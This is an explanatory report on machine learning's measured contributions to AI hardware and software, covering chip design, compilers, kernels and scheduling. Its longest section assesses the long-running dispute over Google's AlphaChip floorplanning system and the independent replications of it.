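# How much machine learning already contributes to its own compute stack

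## The compute stack and what counts as a contribution to it

The compute stack is the set of hardware and software layers that AI systems run on: the chips that do the arithmetic, the design tools behind those chips, the compilers and small programs that translate a model into chip instructions, and the datacenter software that shares machines out among jobs. Companies now apply machine learning to every layer. Google has trained a system to arrange the blocks of its own AI chips, Nvidia has trained others to design circuits, and OpenAI's language models helped to design a chip that will run later OpenAI models. Forecasters of AI progress care about this because better AI could make computation cheaper, and cheaper computation could lead to better AI. It is hard to tell from the announcements how much machine learning has contributed so far, since the published figures measure quite different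 things, from the area of an adder to the number of months a project takes.

### From chip architecture to the scheduler

Chip design starts with an architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory sits beside them, and how data travels between the two. Engineers then write the design in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does at each tick of the clock without specifying particular logic gates. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators, chips that specialise in AI arithmetic, for sale to others. The large cloud companies also design their own, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. They all rely on experienced design partners such as Broadcom and Marvell (Fortune, 2026). Foundries such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufacture the chips. OpenAI joined the companies designing their own chips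 in 2026 with Jalapeño, an inference chip (one for running finished models rather than training them) that it developed with Broadcom.

Physical layout comes between the RTL and the foundry. A synthesis tool converts the code into a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them. An engineer or a program then decides where the large blocks, such as memories, go on the silicon, a step called floorplanning or macro placement. Software places the far more numerous small gates around those blocks and routes the wires. Until the mid-1970s, engineers did all of this by hand. Now they use electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and trade off power, performance and area (PPA). When the design passes its checks, the company sends it for manufacture, a step called tape-out. A mistake found after that can delay the chip by months.

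Researchers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and a compiler turns that description into code for a particular chip. The compiler must make many small choices, such as which operations to fuse so that intermediate results never leave the chip, or how to cut a large array into pieces that fit in fast memory. The best choice differs from chip to chip, so engineers often use autotuning, in which a program searches for the fastest settings on the actual hardware. Google maintains the XLA compiler, and the PyTorch project maintains TorchInductor. This software also has commercial value. In June 2026, Qualcomm agreed to pay about $3.9 billion for Modular, a startup whose software runs models on different processors without chip-specific code.

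Kernels are the layer below the compiler's output. Each one is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Compilers generate many kernels automatically, but specialists at chip companies and AI labs still write the ones that take up most of a model's running time.

The last layer of the stack is the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines. Google's is called Borg. A poor assignment leaves capacity unusable. For example, a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor can't take more jobs, so the memory sits idle even though the company has paid for it.

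Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, surveyed work on these layers and on two more, data supply and power management. They found that language-model research concentrated on building hardware, kernels and compiled code, with much less on running them. Most methods also stay within a single layer, so the literature offers little evidence on whether a gain in one layer persists when that layer is combined with the next.

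### What "AI-designed" can mean

The label covers quite different techniques. The oldest is classical optimization, which involves no learning. An engineer chooses a quantity to minimize, such as total wire length, and an algorithm searches for a layout that keeps it low. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that lower the quantity. It also keeps some that raise it, less and less often as the run goes on, so that the search does not get stuck at the first tolerable layout.

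Specialized machine learning systems each learn a single job. PrefixRL, an Nvidia system, uses reinforcement learning to design the arithmetic circuits inside GPUs. It proposes circuits and receives a reward for meeting the timing limits with little area and power. The DeepLearning.AI article *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that a 64-bit adder from PrefixRL takes up 25% less area than the equivalent from standard design tools. This category also includes learned cost models, which are networks that predict how fast a candidate program will run, so that an autotuner can skip most of the slow measurements on real hardware.

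Language-model agents are the newest approach. A general model reads a specification or existing code, writes a new version, runs the compiler or EDA tool, reads the error messages and timing reports, and tries again. In chip design, *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) similarly distinguishes "neural-augmented solvers" from "agentic orchestrators".

The distinction matters for forecasting because a better general model can improve every agent that runs on it at once. It would not improve the adders PrefixRL designs, because PrefixRL does not run on a general model.

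In practice the techniques are combined, which makes it hard to tell which one deserves credit for a result. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and an evolutionary search keeps the best, so a good result could be due to the model or the search. One of the few direct tests that Shen and colleagues describe involves Primus, an agent that picks configurations for training runs across many GPUs. When a rough performance model scored its ideas, the agent found a projected gain of 2.3%. An exhaustive search over 530 configurations, with the same rough scoring but no language model, found 8.6%. When the developers switched to a scoring model calibrated on real benchmarks, the same agent's projected throughput rose by 36%. Most of that improvement seems to have come from the better scoring model.

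### Three kinds of gain

A contribution to the stack can mean more computation from the same hardware, fewer engineer hours for the same result, or less time from start to finish. For a chip that does not exist yet, "the same hardware" means the same silicon area or the same power. Announcements often mix these three kinds of contribution, but evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Nvidia's NVCell shows that a tool can save a lot of labour without necessarily increasing computation or shortening a project. It lays out the small standard cells from which engineers assemble larger circuits. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, this job used to occupy eight engineers for about ten months, and NVCell does it overnight on a single GPU, saving roughly 80 engineer-months. The cells "match or exceed" human ones in area, power and speed, so the gain in computation could be anything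 from zero upward. The project finishes sooner only if the rest of the work was waiting for the cells.

Another weakness of calendar claims is that they depend on the chosen starting point. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) specifies that the nine months run from the initial RTL. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months for the same chip because they start from the hiring of the team. All of these figures can be correct, but they don't show how much labour the chip took, because none of the sources gives the number of engineers who worked during those months.

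A single report sometimes claims two kinds of contribution. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports both a better design and a shorter schedule, with a year of development allegedly compressed into under five months. PPA covers power, performance and area, and the 14% figure alone doesn't show how the three were weighted.

### From a local gain to a system gain

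Most published figures describe local gains, meaning improvements in one component such as a kernel or a circuit block. What a lab pays for is the system gain, the change in the whole job. Amdahl's law connects them. Set the original running time to 1, let *p* be the share of it that one part takes up, and speed that part up *s* times. Then

new time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Suppose a kernel takes up 20% of a training run's time. Making it twice as fast reduces the run to 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9 of its original time, a 10% saving. Making it ten times as fast reduces the run to 0.82. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would still take 0.8 of its original time, because the rest of the work is unchanged.

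AlphaEvolve sped up a set of kernels used to train Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, and total training time fell by 1%. Shen and colleagues use Amdahl's law to work out *p*, the share of training time spent in those kernels, from these two figures. With *s* = 1.23, the fraction of kernel time saved is 1 − 1/1.23, or about 0.19, and 0.19 × *p* equals 0.01 when *p* is roughly 5%. Both percentages are accurate, but only the 1% belongs in an estimate of the compute saved in training. Better scheduling of jobs across machines affects whole jobs, so *p* is close to 1 and a small percentage improvement can save more compute than a large kernel speedup.

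The same reasoning applies to the other quantities. If adders filled 4% of a chip, a 25% cut in their area would shrink the chip by 1%. Savings in calendar time can be smaller still, because tasks run in parallel. Cutting a ten-week task to one week saves nine weeks if everybody is waiting for it, but nothing if another ten-week task is running at the same time.

### What would have happened anyway

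Ideally, a gain is measured against what the company would have used otherwise, but published baselines are often weaker. Shen and colleagues cite PEAK, which made matrix-multiplication kernels 19.5 times faster on average, but it started from unoptimized kernels. They also cite AwareCompiler, which shrinks programs substantially relative to the raw input, but its average reduction is within 0.05 percentage points of what a standard compiler setting for small code achieves. A comparison can also include a second change that accounts for some of the gain. The Primus project measured a 27% improvement over a published reference, but part of that came from switching to lower-precision numbers, which speeds up computation regardless of who chooses the configuration.

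Beating a strong baseline doesn't show what human engineers would have found with the same time. In *OpenAI x Broadcom* (2025), a podcast episode about the chip that became Jalapeño, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had found "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimized. But he doubted that any of the changes were beyond human designers. He said experts who looked at a change afterwards would typically recognize it as something far down their own list, perhaps another month away.

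Taken at face value, the gain was a month of expert work. But the team had a deadline, and an optimization that isn't ready by tape-out never makes it into that chip, so saving the month gave the chip smaller circuits. The kinds of gain are separate claims, but in a real project one can lead to another. Brockman was recalling this in conversation, and nobody tested the claim by giving the human team an extra month. The models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, although in November 2026 OpenAI was still describing its models' improvements to Jalapeño as "expert-level".

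When OpenAI announced Jalapeño in June 2026, it credited the fast schedule to the joint development of software and hardware, Broadcom's expertise and its own models, without saying how much each contributed. A clean experiment to measure the models' contribution would have two equally good teams design the same chip, one of them without AI, but nobody is likely to pay for that.

Outsiders can rarely supply the missing evidence because it is proprietary. Companies treat their chip layouts, internal tools and datacenter loads as trade secrets, and critics cannot rerun the comparison without them. Much of the long dispute over AlphaChip, Google's floorplanning system, stems from this lack of access.

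Failed attempts also tend to go unreported, because a company that spends three months on an AI tool and gets nothing has little reason to write about it. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examines this problem in a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In that field, weak baselines made results look too good, negative results were underreported, and the two effects compounded. The size of the bias may differ for chips and kernels, but the incentive to publish selectively is, if anything, stronger when the author is also selling the product.

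### Four questions for every case

Given all this, four questions do most of the work of sorting a strong claim from a weak one:

- What did they measure?
- Against what baseline?
- Who did the measuring?
- Did anyone deploy the result?

Deployment is on the list because a simulator can leave out whatever makes the real system difficult. Among the scheduling and serving methods that Shen and colleagues compare, the largest improvements mostly come from simulators and offline tests, while most results on real clusters fall between 1.02 and 1.79 times the reference. The only method in production is a Borg scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Simulator error may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also vary in workload, scale and baseline, and the simulator behind the scheduling system SchedMate came within 3.7% of that project's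 own measurements on a physical cluster. Recovering 0.7% of Google's capacity also probably saves far more machines than doubling the speed of a four-GPU test rig would.

One of OpenAI's figures for the Jalapeño chip illustrates these questions. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. The measurement covers selected blocks of one model, GPT-OSS, and OpenAI says it does not apply to the full model. Calculating the system gain with Amdahl's law would require knowing the blocks' share of total running time. The baseline, existing expert code for the same chip, is respectable, but OpenAI does not say how long the experts spent on it. OpenAI made the measurement itself. Shan and colleagues also benchmarked the chip, at OpenAI's invitation, but they compared it with other companies' chips, so their results cannot isolate what AI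 contributed to its code. As of August, the plan was to start putting Jalapeño into OpenAI's datacenters by the end of the year.

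## AlphaChip and the dispute over chip floorplanning

Outsiders have had more than five years to examine AlphaChip, Google's system for placing macros, compared with a few months for OpenAI's chip, and they still disagree about whether it beats older methods. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) presented it as a way to do in hours what takes engineers months. Few other claims about AI in chip design have had as much independent testing. Google released code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training, and has called it AlphaChip since September 2024.

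### How AlphaChip lays out a block

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory subsystems and compute units, and lay out each one separately. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a block's netlist as a graph of macros and standard cells (small logic gates) connected by wires. AlphaChip takes this graph as its input.

A block can contain millions of standard cells, too many for an agent to place one by one. A conventional program first groups them into a few thousand clusters, according to slides from the NTU EDA Lab, a chip-design group in Taiwan. A graph neural network then computes a numerical description of the netlist from its components and their connections. Because the network works on any graph, the agent can apply what it learned on one netlist to another.

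The block's area is represented as a grid. The agent places macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell, and cannot move earlier ones. After the last macro, an older technique called force-directed placement positions the clusters of standard cells. It pulls connected components together as if the wires were springs, and pushes overlapping ones apart.

Next comes the score. Wiring the block up completely and checking its timing would take far too long to repeat for every practice layout, so AlphaChip uses an estimate, the proxy cost:

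proxy cost = wirelength + *γ* × density + *λ* × congestion

To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the points that a wire must connect and takes half its perimeter. It averages this over all wires and scales it to the size of the block. Density is the average crowding in the fullest 10% of grid cells. Congestion is the estimated share of available wiring space that the layout would use, averaged over the highest 5% of values. The agent's reward is the negative of the proxy cost.

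The weights *γ* and *λ* set how much crowding matters compared with wirelength, and Google has given different values for them. Both are 0.01 in the *Nature* paper. The released code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and Google engineers later recommended 0.5 for both.

The agent receives a reward only when the layout is complete, so it gets little information about which of its hundred or more choices were bad. In the *Nature* paper, the researchers partly addressed this by pretraining the agent for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's TPU chips before giving it a new block. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor, an agent without pretraining needed 48 hours to approach what a pretrained one produced in six.

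The headline claim, from the *Nature* paper, is that AlphaChip takes under six hours to produce floorplans that match or beat human ones in power, performance and area. The six hours exclude pretraining, which is reasonable if a company uses the pretrained model on many blocks. The mention of area is harder to understand, because Goldie and colleagues later explained that they treat area as a fixed constraint rather than optimizing it.

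### The UC San Diego replication

Nobody outside Google could repeat the original experiment, because the TPU netlists are trade secrets. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, instead ran Google's released code on open-source processor designs. Google had supplied two parts of the method, the force-directed placement and the proxy cost calculation, only as compiled programs. The UC San Diego team worked out what these did and published its own versions.

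They reported full results for three chip designs. Ariane is the smallest, with 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220 macros of several sizes, and MemPool Group has 324 macros and more than two million standard cells. The team implemented each design in both an open 45-nanometre technology and a commercial 12-nanometre one, for a total of six test cases.

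AlphaChip had five competitors:

- Simulated annealing, with 320 copies running in parallel for 12.5 hours. It minimized the same proxy cost as AlphaChip.
- RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges, so that they repel each other and spread out.
- AutoDMP, from Nvidia, which moves macros and standard cells at the same time on a GPU. It also searches automatically for good settings of its own parameters.
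- Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, a commercial tool that likewise places macros and standard cells together.
- Human experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego.

The team then ran every layout through the same Cadence software, which placed the standard cells, routed the wires and measured the finished block. The comparison therefore used each layout's actual wiring, power and timing rather than AlphaChip's own estimate.

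AutoDMP and the Cadence placer generally needed the least wire, and on the 12-nanometre BlackParrot AutoDMP used about 40% less than AlphaChip. The human layouts were better overall on the two larger designs. AlphaChip's best results were in timing. On the 45-nanometre Ariane, it had the smallest total delay beyond the clock's deadline of the six methods.

The comparison with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, is the most informative because both methods minimized the same proxy cost, which AlphaChip's designers had chosen. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost in four of the six cases and produced shorter wiring in five, while AlphaChip had better timing in four. The team also ran both methods on 17 older academic benchmarks, and annealing reached a lower proxy cost on all of them.

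The results were mixed against RePlAce, one of the baselines in the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues say that even this weakened version of AlphaChip outperformed RePlAce, and RePlAce's failure on both versions of MemPool supports their claim. RePlAce produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in three of the four cases where it ran, but AlphaChip had better timing in three of those cases and tied in the other.

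#### Help from a commercial tool

Google's code expects a netlist whose components already have rough positions, which it uses to group the standard cells into clusters. In practice, these positions come from commercial design software. The *Nature* paper did not mention this, and some of AlphaChip's quality might come from the commercial software.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on the 45-nanometre Ariane by stacking all the components on a single point before running AlphaChip. They tried three such points. The final layout needed 7% to 10% less wire when AlphaChip started from the commercial tool's positions than when it started from the stacked ones.

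Goldie and colleagues called the experiment contrived. They argued that stacking everything on one point produces badly formed clusters, and that the agent never receives the starting positions. In their own test on a TPU block, they skipped the step that uses the positions and set the clustering program to make evenly sized groups. Wirelength was 5,133 without the starting positions and 5,176 with them, so removing them did no harm.

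The replicators later repeated their experiment with a newer version of Google's code, longer training and a 7-nanometre Ariane. The effect disappeared, and the commercial tool's positions led to slightly more wire than any of the alternatives. On this point the evidence now favours Google, though the original paper should have described the step.

#### Whether the reward tracks chip quality

An agent that lowers the proxy cost is useful only if a lower proxy cost means a better chip. Cheng and colleagues took 15 AlphaChip layouts of the 45-nanometre Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs, and ranked them by proxy cost and by each final measurement. They compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.26 for wirelength and 0.05 for power.

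Goldie and colleagues replied that these correlations are weak but mostly positive, and that machine learning often relies on such signals. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next word. They also objected that the team had used a single 45-nanometre design and excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. Excluding bad layouts does tend to lower a correlation, but the restricted range is also the relevant one, because an engineer choosing between good layouts needs the proxy cost to distinguish between them.

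With 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, the replicators later found a coefficient of 0.40 between proxy cost and wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total timing delay. Ignoring ties, 0.40 means that in about 70% of pairs of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost also has the shorter wiring. For timing the figure is about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A layout with a better proxy cost can still perform worse after routing. For the 7-nanometre MemPool design, the human layout had a proxy cost of 1.61, much worse than AlphaChip's 1.06 (lower is better). But after routing, the human layout needed 10% less wire, used 3% less power and had less than a third of the timing delay.

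More training cannot fix a reward that omits factors important to good placement. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that these include power delivery and electrical characteristics, and favours learning the reward from human experts' layouts.

### Google's objections and the second round of tests

The dispute became much more hostile after Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, released *The False Dawn* (2023), which combined the UC San Diego results with an unpublished study from inside Google. Markov concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also accused the *Nature* authors of withholding essential inputs and said errors undermined their paper's integrity. *Communications of the ACM* published a version of his critique in November 2024.

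Goldie and colleagues responded the same month. They denied misconduct and pointed out that Markov had co-authored the unpublished Google study without disclosing it in his critique. They also noted that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The journal's publisher has since attached an expression of concern to his article while it investigates the disclosures. These are fair reasons to discount Markov's reading of the evidence, but they have no bearing on the UC San Diego measurements, which he did not make. Most of Google's technical reply concerns those measurements.

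Cheng and colleagues then redid their experiments in response to Google's criticisms. Their new paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, went through two rounds of peer review at a leading chip-design journal, which accepted it in December 2025. The review also addressed the complaint that their 2023 paper, an invited conference contribution, had not been peer reviewed.

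#### No pretraining

Google's most important objection was that the replicators had trained the agent from scratch on each design. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go.

The replicators had some excuse for not pretraining. According to the documentation for Google's own code, training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than the published ones, which had used pretraining. Google also hadn't released pretraining scripts, although Goldie and colleagues say the code always supported pretraining, since it only means running the method on several examples.

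In 2024 Google released a version of AlphaChip pretrained on 20 TPU blocks, and the replicators used it for their new tests. Pretraining helped a lot on some of the larger designs. It reduced wirelength by 31% compared with training from scratch on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, and it produced a usable layout on the 7-nanometre MemPool, where training from scratch failed. On Ariane, however, the pretrained agent took about as long as the untrained one to reach a good layout, so the replicators did not see the large time saving that Google had reported.

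Google was therefore right that the 2023 tests had left out something important, but adding it did not change the overall ranking. The table gives routed wirelength, where lower is better, for the nine new test cases. The values are calculated from Cheng and colleagues' figures, with pretrained AlphaChip set to 1.00.

| Design and technology | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
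| Ariane, 45 nm | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

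The Cadence placer's layouts used less wire than AlphaChip's in all nine cases. AlphaChip's layouts had better timing than annealing's in more than half of the cases and better timing than the Cadence placer's in three. AlphaChip also reached a lower proxy cost than annealing on all three versions of MemPool, the design with the most standard cells.

Part of the objection is unresolved. Google pretrains its agent on TPU blocks and then uses it on other TPU blocks, which are probably similar. The replicators had to apply an agent pretrained on TPU blocks to quite different processors. They tried to reproduce Google's situation by pretraining on seven altered copies of Ariane, but the result was worse than with Google's pretrained agent. When they did the same with MemPool, training failed once the copies varied too much. They did not determine whether more computing power would have solved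 this.

#### Too little computing power

The *Nature* paper used 512 processes to collect experience for the agent, along with 16 GPUs. In 2023 the replicators used 26 processes and eight GPUs. In the new tests they increased the number of processes to 256 but still used eight GPUs.

The replicators defend their setup with a 2022 paper by Google engineers, who recommended eight GPUs and reported that extra collectors speed up training without changing the final quality. That experiment used at most eight GPUs, so it can't rule out a benefit from 16. The replicators' test on Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the only one of its test cases that Google has made public, is more convincing. They reached a proxy cost of 0.76 with the pretrained agent, slightly better than Google's published 0.79, so they seem to be running the method properly, at least on this design.

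Even there, according to an estimate made before routing, annealing needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip, and the Cadence placer needed 21% less. The human layout needed about as much wire as AlphaChip's.

The demand for more computing power also weakens AlphaChip's case. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the pretrained agent ran for 64 hours on eight GPUs and several CPU servers, while the Cadence placer took 20 minutes on eight CPU threads. The human experts finished each design in under 12 hours, far less than the weeks or months Google describes. However, a fixed test design is easier than a production block whose netlist keeps changing.

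#### Training that stopped early

Goldie and colleagues reasonably criticized the replicators' training runs, based on the published training curves for four of the six original cases. Two runs were still improving when they stopped, and the other two had gone wrong partway through.

For the new tests, the replicators doubled the recommended number of training iterations from 200 to 400 and generally restarted failed runs at least twice before giving up, but some still failed. They also found that one run could produce a good layout and another nothing usable, even with the same design, settings, random seed and machine. Simulated annealing, by contrast, always gives the same answer for a given seed.

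On the 7-nanometre version of Ariane, annealing's average wirelength over ten runs was 11% lower than AlphaChip's over nine, so chance doesn't explain annealing's advantage. Those AlphaChip runs started from scratch, so they are weaker evidence of how much the pretrained agent's results vary.

#### Old manufacturing technology

Google designs its TPUs for manufacturing processes of 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities than in older processes. Goldie and colleagues argued that results at 45 and 12 nanometres were unrepresentative, and that the weights in the proxy cost probably needed adjusting for those older processes.

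The replicators also tested an academic 7-nanometre technology, and the results in the table are much the same as at the older nodes. They built larger versions of Google's 7-nanometre Ariane by combining two or four copies. The largest has 532 macros, and Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500. The pretrained agent took 189 hours on this version, compared with ten for annealing, and its layout needed more wire.

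These test designs still differ from a TPU. The academic technology is modelled on a modern manufacturing process but isn't used in any factory, and four copies of one small processor are more repetitive than a real block of that size. Google's public file for Ariane also lacks the information needed for full routing and timing checks. The objection is weaker than in 2024, but only tests on modern commercial designs could remove it.

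#### Unfair competitors

Goldie and colleagues also thought it unfair to compare a 2020 method with secret commercial software that was released years later and could have borrowed from AlphaChip. But Cadence has included its macro placer in its design software since 2019. The replicators ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 generations on the 7-nanometre Ariane, and all three produced layouts with 13% to 17% less wire than pretrained AlphaChip's, though with somewhat worse timing. They dropped AutoDMP from the new comparison because it appeared after the *Nature* paper.

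A better argument is that the new tests are unfair to AlphaChip as it exists now. Google recommends replacing the force-directed step with DREAMPlace, a more modern program for placing standard cells. The replicators left that option out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the method in the *Nature* paper. They ran some experiments with DREAMPlace at a reviewer's request and posted the results online, but the reviewers later advised against including them in the article. The published tests are therefore strong evidence about the 2021 claims but weaker evidence about Google's current tool.

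### *Nature*'s review and the lawsuit

*Nature* had meanwhile carried out its own investigation. In September 2023 it added a note to the 2021 paper about criticism of the performance claims, and retracted a favourable commentary that Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the UC San Diego team, had written to accompany the paper. Kahng had changed his assessment after learning more about the methods.

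The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter from a senior editor at the journal, who wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* removed its note that September and published an addendum with more details of the method, including the use of starting positions. At the same time, Google released the pretrained agent and introduced the name AlphaChip, as announced in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

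This outcome counts against the accusations of misconduct, but it is less useful for deciding whether AlphaChip beats other methods, because the addendum did not include the TPU data that outsiders would need to repeat the experiment. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction from outside Google. Goldie and colleagues say that a separate team at Google reproduced the results before the code was released.

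The lawsuit concerns the unpublished Google study that Markov later relied on. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer, led the internal challenge to AlphaChip and helped write the study, which claimed that a stronger version of simulated annealing outperformed AlphaChip. Google refused to publish the study in early 2022 and dismissed Chatterjee that March. He sued for wrongful dismissal, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for objecting to misleading claims about the technology during talks over a large cloud-computing deal.

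Google's account is different. According to a court declaration that Goldie and colleagues quote, an internal committee found that the experiments did not support the study's conclusions. Chatterjee alleges in his complaint that the committee was chaired by people who reported to Jeff Dean, a co-author of the *Nature* paper. According to another declaration, Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence.

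In July 2023 a judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that Chatterjee had plausibly alleged retaliation. The judge did not decide whether his allegations were true, and a ruling on his firing would not settle which algorithm places macros better.

### What production use can show

Google's best answer to its critics may be that its own engineers use AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which went to manufacture in August 2020, 15 in the TPU v5p, and 25 in Trillium, the sixth TPU generation. Google's Axion processor, a general-purpose datacenter chip, contains seven. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, AlphaChip reduced wirelength by an average of 3.2% in the v5e and 6.2% in Trillium, compared with layouts by Google's TPU design team.

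Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research paper. This seems unlikely, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project, and a team with a deadline would hardly keep increasing its use of a tool that made its chips noticeably worse. Goldie and colleagues also say they had to work for a long time to win the design team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better. Production use is therefore good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts pass the checks for a real chip, and that Google's engineers find them at least competitive with their own.

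It is much weaker evidence that the engineers could not have done as well with another method. If they had used annealing or the Cadence placer on the same 25 blocks, they might have saved more wire, or less. The averages would also overstate how well AlphaChip would do on a typical block if they cover only the blocks where the team preferred its layout.

In May 2020, Google compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on four, with three ties. It beat the other on 15 and lost on one, with four ties.

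This was a sensible design, and the result is hard to reconcile with the UC San Diego tests. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks because Google pretrained it on them and chose the reward weights with modern chips in mind. Google may also have run the commercial tools with less suitable settings. Nobody outside the company can check, because the blocks are secret and, according to Goldie and colleagues, the tools' licences prohibit public comparisons.

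Even if Google's wirelength figures are right, the gain is limited to the blocks that AlphaChip laid out. The UC San Diego measurements give a rough idea of how much power shorter wiring saves. On the 12-nanometre MemPool, the Cadence layout had 14% less wire than AlphaChip's and used 8% less power. On the 12-nanometre BlackParrot, 34% less wire saved only 5% of the power, and on the 7-nanometre Ariane, 17% less wire made almost no difference. If the TPU blocks behave similarly, 6.2% less wire would save between nothing and about 3.5% of their power. Faster clocks or a shorter project could add to the benefit. Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip speeds up the design cycle but gives no figure for the time saved.

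All of these gains are relative to human layouts. AlphaChip's contribution could be zero or even negative compared with the best conventional software, which is the more relevant comparison for estimating how much machine learning has added to Google's computing power.

The industry's response has been mixed. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, announced in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips, and AlphaChip's core developers have since founded a company, Ricursive, based on the same ideas. But Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to improve core design algorithms with reinforcement learning had not "really panned out". Although Synopsys competes with AlphaChip, it also sells machine learning tools for other parts of the design process, so it has no obvious reason to dismiss the whole approach.

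A public test could resolve much of the dispute. Google would run the current AlphaChip with the settings, pretraining and computing power of its choice, and independent engineers would run annealing and the commercial placers on the same designs. Everyone would measure the layouts with the same software. Google complained in 2024 that the replicators would not share the netlists it needed, but they have now published their open test cases, so Google could take part without revealing anything about a TPU. In December 2024 the editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM* invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical response for peer review. As of 2026, Google had not published results from a test like this.

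## Machine learning in commercial chip-design software

Synopsys sells one of the most widely used reinforcement learning products in chip design, DSO.ai (for "Design Space Optimization"), which it introduced in 2020. Cadence sells a competitor called Cerebrus. Both products adjust the settings of ordinary design software, run it again, and learn from the results which settings to try next. They don't change the software's core algorithms, and Thomas Andersen of Synopsys thinks reinforcement learning has done little for those.

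### Searching over settings

A design flow is the sequence of programs that turns RTL into a finished layout. Each program has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the standard cells or how much effort to spend on avoiding congestion. The settings interact. A denser layout shortens the wires, for example, but may leave too little room to route them. Twenty settings with three options each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and one run through the flow can take hours or days. An engineer can try only a tiny fraction of them and must choose which mostly from experience.

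*DSO.ai* (Verma, 2024) describes how the Synopsys product makes these choices. The state is the design at some stage of the flow, such as the netlist just produced by the synthesis tool. An action runs the next stage with particular settings and produces a new state, such as a placed netlist. An intermediate measurement, such as congestion, can serve as an early reward, so the system can detect that a run is going badly before the flow ends.

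A cluster of computers carries out many runs at once. A central model compares them and can stop a poor run, copy a promising one, or continue it with different settings. The engineer then picks from a range of layouts that trade off power, timing and area differently. The design changes many times before tape-out, and each new search starts from what the system learned in the last one.

AlphaChip chooses a particular grid cell for a memory, while DSO.ai might run a conventional placer with a new density limit. This makes DSO.ai safer, because every completed run produces a layout that the company's normal checks can evaluate, and if the engineers include their own settings among the runs, the search can't leave them with a worse layout than they already had. DSO.ai can also rank finished layouts by the measurements engineers care about, while AlphaChip has to rely on its proxy cost. However,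 DSO.ai can only find layouts that the existing software can produce.

The two approaches overlap somewhat. In *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Optimization for Superior Performance, Power and Productivity in Chip Design*, Andersen (2022) includes macro placement among the things DSO.ai can vary. Nvidia's AutoDMP places macros and also searches over its own parameters.

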